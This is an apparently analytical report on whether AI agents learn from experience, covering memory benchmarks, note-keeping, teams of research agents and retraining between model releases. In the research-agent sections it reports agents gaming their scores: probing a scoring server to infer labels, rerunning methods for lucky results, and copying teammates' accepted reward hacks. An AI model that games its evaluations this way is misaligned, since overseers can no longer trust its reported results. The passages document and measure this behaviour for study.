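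The choice of task sequence also affects what a test of memory can show. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with sequences in which later tasks deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows. Good and bad memory designs performed almost alike on the ordinary sequences and differed more clearly on the ones built for reuse. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes lowered performance. A company whose tasks have little in common should therefore expect less from memory than most benchmarks suggest.

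The most realistic workplace test is less informative about memory. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent helps a chip company maintain an old processor design. At the first level, it lists the bug fixes that affect the company's chips. At later levels, it needs that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, support a security review and write a notice for customers. An agent passes a level only if its work satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items.

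The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission each. When it received feedback after a failure and could try again, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels of 28 tasks. Across 17 systems, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. This improvement reflects the value of feedback and another try at the same assignment. The exam did not include a comparison in which agents lost their memory between tasks, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the 47.7% depended on experience.

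The exam shows how much the software around a model matters. Six models ran in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback and a second attempt, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Memory may account for some of the difference, but the programs probably differ in many other ways.

### Practice at a board game

Earthborne Rangers is a good test of practice because few models are likely to have learned it in training. The player chooses a deck of cards and explores a wilderness. Epoch AI uses a part of the game that has up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced human two to four hours. A model normally plays it ten times, and its score is the better of the last two attempts. The model can use the rulebook, a card database and a folder for its own notes.

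In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 learned almost nothing over as many as 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert human. Poor notes were part of the problem, but the models also kept returning to a few of the 32 broad types of deck, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. An agent that tries the same plan every time has little new to write down, however good its memory system is.

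The models also struggled to apply good advice. Each round of play can cost the player cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to this effect and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide from an experienced player, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. (A later, more detailed guide had a larger effect.)

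The result was out of date within months. Epoch AI began to measure learning by comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, in which the model was told that it had to score well immediately. At the time of an outside audit in July, these learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one of the settings, and other leading models reached two to three more. These gains are substantial in a game with 21 objectives, and the models made them with fixed weights and a folder of notes.

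Scores on EBR-bench rose even faster than learning did. Epoch AI found that, starting with GPT-6 Astra, leading models could beat the median human on average and occasionally match the best. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen explained in their *EBR-bench update* for Epoch AI (2026) that Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would again measure a broader range of play.

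Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them because they added little. The models may still have been learning, since going from 10 playthroughs to 18 is less than one doubling of experience. A shipyard on an ordinary learning curve would also have improved only modestly over that range.

### Do stronger models learn more from their notes?

The board game results suggest that memory becomes more useful as models improve, and so does a test that Anthropic reported when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The test used Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

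The comparison is appropriate because both models played with and without the files. But Anthropic's announcement did not give the underlying scores, so an improvement three times as large could still be small. The company also had an interest in making its new model look good. The result is best read as support for Epoch AI's finding, which came from an outside group and a different game.

Within a single generation of models, the pattern is much less clear. Opus 4.7 was a stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, but it gained less on Continual Learning Bench (19.5% compared with 25.4%). It also gained the least of the three models that Guan and colleagues tested, despite having the best average score without experience. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the three, gained more even though it wrote many narrow skills and seldom reused them. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library of skills, reused them more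 often and gained the most. General ability seems to help with memory, but training specifically for this kind of work may matter just as much.

The newest models are very good at learning within one stretch of work. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive puzzles and counts how many actions it needs to solve them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. If an agent can work out an unfamiliar environment faster than a person but gains only two or three objectives from eight practice games, it probably loses much of what it works out before it can use it later. Different tasks may explain part of the contrast, but the agent's notes are an obvious place to look for the loss.

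### Why a useful note is hard to write

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an internet forum, gives the best short account of the difficulty. It describes a model that has to answer the question "What do I know that a fresh instance doesn't" and then write down the useful part in as few words as possible.

Deciding what to write in notes for later instances is hard because a model working on a task draws both on its weights, which those instances will share, and on its context, which will disappear. Both are equally available while the model is writing, and nothing marks which one a piece of information came from. The model may therefore fill the notes with information that is already in the weights, or leave out the one fact from its context that the rest of the work depended on.

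The writer of a note also has to predict how the reader will react. A new instance has no memory of why a note seemed important and may take it too seriously. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to bring up notes from the start of its context even when they were irrelevant to the question. Unlike a human colleague, a new instance usually cannot ask what a puzzling instruction meant, because the instance that wrote it has finished its session.

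A good note records when and how a fact was learned, as well as the fact itself. "Electronics prices are in cents" is correct until the migration, but after that a reader can't tell from it which of the two price columns to use. The longer note "Electronics prices were in cents at question 12, when the table had one price column" gives a later reader a reason to check. Such details are easy to leave out because they don't help with the task at hand.

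Someone also has to maintain the notes. Generality Labs, which audited the board game test for Epoch AI, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that wants good work from its agents has good reason to schedule the cleanup.

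Developers could also train models to write better notes. The essay proposes having one instance finish a task and write notes, then giving those notes to a new instance and rewarding the model for how well the new instance does. Most of the new tasks would resemble the first, but a few would be unrelated so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. A small penalty for length would keep the notes short. The author had not tested the idea, but it addresses the main difficulty because the model would learn from readers who lack the writer's context.

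Even excellent notes take up space, and the essay estimates how much. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and a typical task needs half of it. If the model kept its full history, the window would be full after two tasks. If it instead wrote 1,000 tokens of notes after each task and always kept them in view, the other half of the window would hold notes from 500 tasks, or 50 days of work at ten tasks a day. At 100 tokens per task, it would hold 500 days of notes. Longer documents can stay on disk, with only a line in the window giving their location, but then the instance has to realize that it should open them.

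## Research agents that carry lessons between projects and share them between copies

Notes from a past project are worth including in the context window only if they improve a later project. In research, an AI workforce can pass lessons from one project to the next and between copies working at the same time.

### Thirty-minute research projects in sequence

Qin and colleagues built Continual AutoResearch to measure what research agents carry from one project to the next. Each task is a small machine-learning project. The agent gets data, writes and runs code, submits any number of solutions, and has to choose a final one within 30 minutes. It never sees its scores on the hidden test data.

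The tasks come from nine families, in sequences of three to five. In three families, the agent predicts different outcomes from one artificial data set, so what it learns about the data in one task may help in later ones. In another, it looks for the formula behind noisy measurements. Three involve forecasting electricity use or road traffic, and the last two are ordinary prediction contests on tables of data. The public data sets had neutral names so that agents would not recognize them and apply a known solution.

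Five agents worked through every sequence twice, once stateful and once stateless. The main measure was how early an agent had a good solution. After each run, Qin and colleagues scored every submission on the hidden data and averaged the best score so far over the whole time budget B:

efficiency = (1 / B) × ∫ (best score so far at time t) dt, from t = 0 to t = B

Scores run from 0 to 100 and count as zero until the first valid submission. An agent that submits an 80-point solution after ten minutes and never improves it gets 53. If it submits the same solution after five minutes, it gets 67.

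| Agent | Gain in efficiency | Gain in final result | Minutes to first valid solution, stateless | Minutes to first valid solution, stateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 18.7 | 9.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |

*Averages from Qin and colleagues over the 32 tasks that had a predecessor in their sequence.*

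All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but their lead over the stateless agents shrank as the deadline approached. The average lead was 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results, and nearly all of that improvement came from two of the nine families. It gained 41.2 points on the formulas, 18.5 on one of the forecasting families, and an average of about 1.2 on the other seven. Each figure comes from one pair of runs, so a couple of lucky sequences could account for most of the improvement.

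### What the head start consists of

A rough calculation suggests that most of the efficiency gains come from finding a valid solution earlier. With experience, Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, which is almost a third of the budget. Its stateless runs ended at about 73 points, so having a solution of that quality 9.2 minutes earlier would add about 22 points, and the measured gain was 21.3. The same calculation gives about 20 points for Sonnet 4.6, 9 for Opus 5, 6 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2 for GPT-5.4, all close to the measured figures.

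Qin and colleagues similarly concluded, using three controls, that experience gave agents a faster or better start but did not make them better at improving a solution once they had one. The first control counted only as many solutions from each run as the less productive run of the pair had submitted. The second measured time from each run's first valid solution, to remove the benefit of reaching one early. Sonnet 4.6 kept about 6.5 points of its gain under either control, because its first solutions were also better. The other four agents' gains were between −1.1 and +1.7 points. The third and strictest control also subtracted the first solution's score, leaving only the progress an agent made after it. All five gains then became slightly negative.

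Averaged over the five agents, experience cut the time to a first valid solution from 12.8 minutes to 7.9, or by 38%. A factory on an 80% learning curve needs about four units to achieve a similar reduction, but it saves time on the whole job. The agents saved time on the opening stage, much like a scientist who already has code for loading the data. On longer projects, the saving would be large if it grew in proportion to the project's length, but trivial if it stayed at a few minutes. We can't tell from thirty-minute tasks which is right. The one test that varied the time budget is a little discouraging, because the efficiency gain for GPT-5.6-Sol on one artificial family shrank as the budget grew from 15 minutes to an hour.

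It is also unclear whether more experience brings a larger benefit. On the artificial data sets, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on later tasks than on the first, as expected from a learning curve. But when Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two, four or six earlier tasks before the same weather forecast, the benefit to its first solution leveled off after four. With six earlier tasks, its efficiency was 31 points worse than with none. They ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't look like continued improvement.

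The small number of runs limits the main results too. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison three times, but only for GPT-5.6-Sol, and the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this small relative to the overall effects, but it is more than the whole gain for GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.4. The evidence is convincing for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but for the other three models it is mainly that their results moved in the same direction.

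### Insight cards

A stateful agent could improve by reusing an old script without having learned any scientific lesson. To separate these effects, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task and let only "insight cards" pass between tasks. An agent wrote these cards after its experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence in it, where it applied, what to do about it and when it would fail.

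Four of the agents worked through a sequence of energy forecasts under three conditions. They received cards from earlier tasks in the same sequence, cards from an unrelated sequence, or no cards.

Sonnet 4.6 ended 14.7 points higher with relevant cards than with none, and GPT-5.4 ended 5.0 points higher. Unrelated cards raised their final results by nearly the same amounts, 14.9 and 4.8 points, so these gains are not good evidence that the lessons were useful. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had almost the same final results with relevant cards as with none.

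Some of the cards about the wrong project came from other forecasting work, such as weekly health data and daily exchange rates, so they may have helped by carrying general good practice. Or the runs without cards may have gone badly by chance, which would make any cards look helpful. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that Sonnet's large stateful gain on the energy forecasts owed little to what it had learned about energy.

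Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered their efficiency. The fourth agent, Sonnet 4.6, produced a weaker first solution with relevant cards but had much higher efficiency.

In one example from the logs, a card worked as intended. An agent forecasting solar power read on the card that a repeating seasonal pattern had explained most of the variation in earlier series. It treated this as a hypothesis, checked the new data, and changed the period from 96 time steps to 288. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent that had unrelated cards. The second agent closed much of the gap by the end, when its error was 0.48 and the first agent's was 0.41.

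On another energy task, Sonnet 4.6 had 21 relevant cards, including notes on data that looked almost identical. It found a best-known type of model in the cards and built one within ten minutes. With unrelated cards, it took more than 21 minutes but searched more widely and ended with a lower error (0.543 instead of 0.588). With no memory, it did slightly better still.

Opus 5 overcorrected after missing a deadline. On its first task in one contest, it launched a large set of experiments before saving anything, ran out of time and submitted nothing. It then wrote itself a rule to submit a valid solution within about three minutes. The rule prevented another empty submission, but on the next task Opus trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two valid attempts. The stateless agent made eight and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for Opus. Other programs were using the same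 computer, which may explain some of the difference in speed. Qin and colleagues chose these cases because they were easy to interpret, so the cases don't show how often such problems occur.

### Nine agents with a common forum

At the car and truck plants described earlier, a second shift achieved most of the first shift's gain within weeks. Lessons should transfer even more easily between copies of one model, since they can read each other's complete records. Whether the copies benefit depends on what they share and how they use it.

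In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on a team of nine agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The agents worked on a problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for the future difficulty of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

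performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as if it had seen the correct answers.

Each of the nine agents had its own workspace and began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as changing the weight given to each training example. The agents could post findings to a common forum, upload their code to shared storage and download what the others had written. A remote server scored their attempts.

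Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five more days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

Part of that difference comes from the conditions. The agents started with the humans' code and could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test data into practice data. Some agents also cheated. One found it could work out the correct label by changing a single answer and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

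Tests on new problems are a better guide to how much the agents had discovered. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, scores rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The trial was limited to that one method and a simple way of scoring. Still, much of what nine agents had learned together in 800 hours seems to have been about one pair of small models and one data set. It resembles the local knowledge that Pennsylvania's heart surgeons could not take to their next hospital.

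In a second run, the nine agents kept the forum but had no assigned directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and recovered somewhat less than 0.69 of the gap. Sharing may have caused the convergence, because agents copy the leading approach. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas independently, and Wen and colleagues did not run a team without a forum to separate the two explanations.

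### Twenty-eight human researchers

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had a larger human comparison and ten problems instead of one. It assigned teams of five Opus 4.8 agents to train small models out of faults such as deception or flattering the user. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard. Each attempt started in a new session, with a file of notes on what the agent had already tried. Apart from what they could look up, the agents could therefore carry lessons across the roughly 150 attempts only through written memory.

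Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had all published on at least one of the faults, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of them. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the humans could not test or revise their ideas. The most striking figures in Anthropic's own summary also compare different kinds of averages. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best results of whole runs, each with many attempts, while the humans' figure averages the ideas of six people. In the summary's comparison of the best method with the best idea, the agents lead by only 20%. The results still show that agents with feedback and inexpensive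 experiments can outperform experts who have neither, but they provide little evidence about how the two would compare if both could learn from their results.

Starting with a human idea did not help the agents either. The 30 runs that began from one did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues then gave each of the five agents on a team a different human idea and measured the variety of their methods. On their scale, 3 bits means the agents used eight families of methods equally, and 0 means they all used the same one. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and in the second half of the runs every type of team was near 0.4 bits.

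This conflicts with the April result, in which different starting points helped a lot. The August result is statistically stronger, because the test had seven runs of each kind while the April report shows one team per condition. But the August test covered only one fault, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Whether different starting points help may depend on the problem. If one published method works well, as with most of these faults, early agreement does little harm. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and the agents still made steady progress.

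### Does sharing itself help?

A team of agents can beat a single agent or a human even if sharing contributes nothing, because several agents also make more attempts. The effect of sharing is probably modest. Suppose nine copies have each finished the same number of projects on a 90% learning curve. If they pool everything, each can draw on nine times as much experience, and its next project takes about 28% fewer hours than it would without sharing. A few noisy runs could easily miss a difference of that size.

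The April study did not include a run without sharing. During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings: a keyword search, a remote search tool, and copying all findings into each agent's own workspace. Copying worked best, apparently because agents could browse and find things they would not have known to search for. These comparisons were informal and did not test whether sharing was better than not sharing.

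When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on one fault, the share of the gap that a five-agent team closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than that. In the same test, agents that lost internet access but kept a literature review prepared in advance scored higher, at 29.4%. Losing the internet is unlikely to have made them better researchers, yet its apparent effect was about as large as the forum's, so the six-point drop is weak evidence that the forum helped.

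Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, came closer. Their system had three analyst agents, which studied past results and proposed experiments, and six agents that ran them. All nine used Sonnet 4.6. They shared a log of every experiment, a forum for criticizing proposals, the best program so far and a list of dead ends. When progress stalled, the agents regrouped around new directions.

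One task was to improve the training of a small language model through five-minute experiments. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level a single agent reached after 65. In a second comparison, both started from a program the team had already improved over 50 experiments. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

The single agent in that second comparison had the same list of dead ends as the team, so lack of information about past failures cannot explain its result. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. The team's first improvement came from changing the order of two steps inside the model, a change the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts. Knowing what failed evidently isn't enough for an agent to work out what to try instead. The team also used more text for reasoning and discussion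 than the single agent did, which the experiment counts don't include.

Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Task | Full team | No comments between agents | No shared record or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart risks of drugs | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Binding of drugs to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
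| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

*Each task has its own scale.*

The full team did best on all four tasks, which suggests that sharing helps. On the cell task, removing the shared record cut the result by more than half. But on the two drug tasks, agents that shared nothing did better than agents that kept the shared record but could not comment on each other's work. The simpler explanation for this is chance, since the table has one figure per condition and no margin of error, though an undiscussed record could mislead people and programs alike. Removing the record also left each agent to run the whole process alone, so the last column reflects the loss of both sharing and specialized analysts.

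*Learning to Share* (2026) has the cleanest comparison, though not on research. Several teams of agents worked in parallel on the same question from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They had either no shared memory or one whose contents a trained controller selected. The shared memory raised accuracy and shortened running time at every number of teams tested. This is good evidence that selective sharing can reduce duplicated work. But the teams shared intermediate results on one question at a time, so the study leaves open how much a lesson from one research project helps another copy with the next.

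None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing on research. A fairly simple test could do so by comparing agents with and without access to each other's findings, while keeping their number, roles and budget the same. The comparison would have to be repeated enough times to measure the noise, which would be expensive because each repetition is a complete research run.

That test matters more with larger teams. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work for nearly 12 days without a central planner or assigned tasks. The agents used Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software, as their shared memory. Every entry linked to the work it built on, and the system pointed agents toward neglected branches as well as leading ones. Their task was to set up a new language model from parts of 141 others without any training. They made 1,703 contributions and closed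 62% of the gap to a conventionally trained model of similar size. The agents reused and checked each other's work, according to the record, but nobody knows how far 13 agents working separately would have got.

Agents with access to a shared memory also may not use it. In *CORAL* (2026), a system whose agents coordinate through common files, they could fail to read the files or add to them.

### How errors spread between copies

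When agents share a record, a false lesson can waste everyone's time instead of just one agent's. A leaderboard makes this more likely because it draws attention to the highest scores, some of which are high by luck. Suppose a team tries 150 equally good methods, and random error moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The best score will be about 8 points too high. Other agents will copy that method, extend it and explain why it works, even though it is no better than the rest.

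Agents can also rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved such reruns. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating, but an agent choosing what to build on during the run could not be sure that a method's score was free of it.

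Bad habits spread in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that coding agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Many copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, although one of the models tested never did. The habit could carry over to a new task within the same conversation, but this largely stopped when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

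Starting new sessions with short notes may therefore filter out some bad habits, but it also loses useful detail. It doesn't catch false claims in the notes, because for that someone has to repeat the experiment. Gao and colleagues required a second run with different random settings before a small improvement could become the team's new starting point, and Agora lists verification as a separate kind of contribution. Both checks use experiments that could have tested new ideas, but they are probably worthwhile in a large team, because checking a result once takes the same amount of work however many agents might rely on it.

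Agreement between copies is a poor substitute for such checks, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is even weaker evidence after they have read each other's findings.

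## Retraining as learning between model releases

When copies of one model share a mistake, a warning in a common file helps only the instances that read and follow it. Retraining can remove the mistake from the weights. A developer trains a new or updated model, partly on records of what earlier models did, and every instance of the new model starts with the results of that training.

### From a finished task to training material

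Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a payroll program. The software that runs the agent saves the request, each command, each result and the final code. The model's developer then needs to know whether the repair worked. Code often comes with automated tests, so the developer can pick out the runs that passed without anyone reading them.

A record can become training material in two ways. The developer can use the successful run as an example, and training then adjusts the weights to make similar commands more likely in similar situations. Or the developer can keep only the broken program and its tests as a practice environment. The new model attempts the repair many times, and reinforcement learning makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Examples mostly teach what an earlier model could already do, whereas in a practice environment the new model may find a better repair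 than the one on record. Even a failed run is useful for this, because the new model can practice on an unsolved problem as long as it has a good test.

The developer trains on a large mixture of such material, tests the new model for faults and releases it. If an agent cheated to pass a weak test, its run gets through the filter with the legitimate ones, and training can spread the trick to every future instance instead of a few teammates.

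Developers publish little about how they retrain their models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), Anthropic trained its Opus 5 model on public and proprietary data, including text generated by other models, but did not disclose its methods. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the data came from real work.

### What drops out on the way

Much of the most valuable experience is never used in retraining because it belongs to customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes and would not train new Claude models on it. A bank's agents could therefore make the same mistake ten thousand times, and the next model might still make it. A developer has more freedom to train on its own employees' work.

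The filter then removes most judgments. Tests can show that the payroll repair worked, but not that repairing the old program was wiser than replacing it. A program can score a research experiment within minutes, but the field may need years to find out whether the experiment was worth running. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such decisions, but training then teaches the new model what the graders approve of, even when they are wrong.

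Knowledge of one team's codebase is also poorly suited to training. It's useless to other customers, it could leak to them, and the code may have changed by the time the new model comes out. A fact that appears in only a few records also tends to have little effect on the weights. Retraining can preserve a general habit, such as inspecting a table before rerunning an old query, but probably not the name of the column that caused the trouble. The car plant described earlier kept almost the opposite kind of lesson, since many of its improvements were corrections to one station on one line.

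Developers sometimes leave experience out of training even when it passes every check. Anthropic, for example, deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, although software can easily verify whether a break-in succeeded.

### One developer's releases in 2026

The learning curve of a stateless workforce rises in steps. It stays flat until a new release, when every instance that switches to the new model improves at once. The improvement is the same whether a customer has given the old model a million tasks or none. In Wright's formula, a factory improves with its own output, but a customer using a stateless workforce mostly has to wait for the next release.

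Anthropic's two most capable lines of models show how long the wait was in 2026.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | First in its line |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

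*Compiled from Anthropic's *Release notes* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).*

After Opus 4.6, a new Opus came out every eight weeks on average. Anthropic launched twelve models in about nine months, including four in the smaller Sonnet and Haiku lines. The capability available to users also dropped once, when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch. Its users had to use other models for nineteen days, until Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

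Experience with one model can take longer than the eight weeks between releases to improve a later one, because a developer can have several models in training at once. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, and Opus 5, which replaced it, had a knowledge cutoff in the same month. Opus 5's main training text could therefore have included almost nothing from the public use of Opus 4.8, although later stages of training may have used newer records.

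A dispute in July also suggests how long the delay is. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5, which means training on Fable 5's answers. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. If Hancock is right, a lesson that an agent learns on the job probably takes a few months to reach customers through retraining, even when nothing filters it out, and could arrive two Opus releases later.

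### How large the steps are

Improvements between releases vary a lot in size. Anthropic called Opus 4.8 "a modest but tangible improvement" on Opus 4.7, though the new model was about four times less likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Opus 5 followed eight weeks later and was a much larger step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, at a lower cost per task.

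The best outside evidence on how fast these steps add up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

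METR measured this with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capabilities index that combines the results of many benchmarks. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

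Some of this progress had not reached customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit an unchanged pace apart from a single jump in the spring, when Anthropic gave a few organizations its Mythos Preview model. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's own agents may therefore be a step or more ahead of everyone else's.

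Releasing models more often can also make progress look faster than it is. If a company's best internal model improves steadily and the company starts releasing every two months instead of every four, each release improves on the last by half as much, and the long-run rate of public progress stays the same. But during the changeover, the public models catch up with the internal ones, which looks like acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tries to avoid this problem by drawing a sloping line between record-setting releases instead of a flat one, and its broad conclusions hold with either kind of line.

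METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace is still the best available estimate, but it applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a developer can most easily check and train on. Progress in judgment could be much slower, and these figures would not show it.

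### Experience, methods and compute

Larger or faster steps between model releases are not evidence that models are learning more from their work. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, mainly AI systems helping with research and engineering at Anthropic. This figure covers only the increase in pace. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, or about two fifths of current progress.

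Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of how much this helps. The company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. Here one model's work improves the next model, but not through learning. If an instance writes a faster training program, that program is like Calship's new cranes. The next model would benefit from it even if Anthropic deleted every record of how the instance wrote it.

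In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, which means getting more from the same computing power. Kaplan has data that outsiders lack. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Public estimates had typically been higher. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

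His comparison of two stages of training is more useful here. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and does not affect this number. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The gap is wider between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137.

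Models can evidently improve a great deal without better pretraining. This is encouraging for learning from experience, because records of real work, and practice environments built from them, would mostly be used in the training that follows pretraining. But a developer can also write its own exercises, buy them or have a model generate them, and a model that improves by training on these may have learned nothing from the real work that earlier models did.

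nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, has a related objection to crediting AI agents with the acceleration. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it started using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic simply did so later.

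The timing makes this plausible, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But METR also judged how much AI was helping by October 2026, using internal evidence that a public trend line can't replace. Both explanations could easily be right for different parts of the year. Neither attributes much to what models learned from customers' work.

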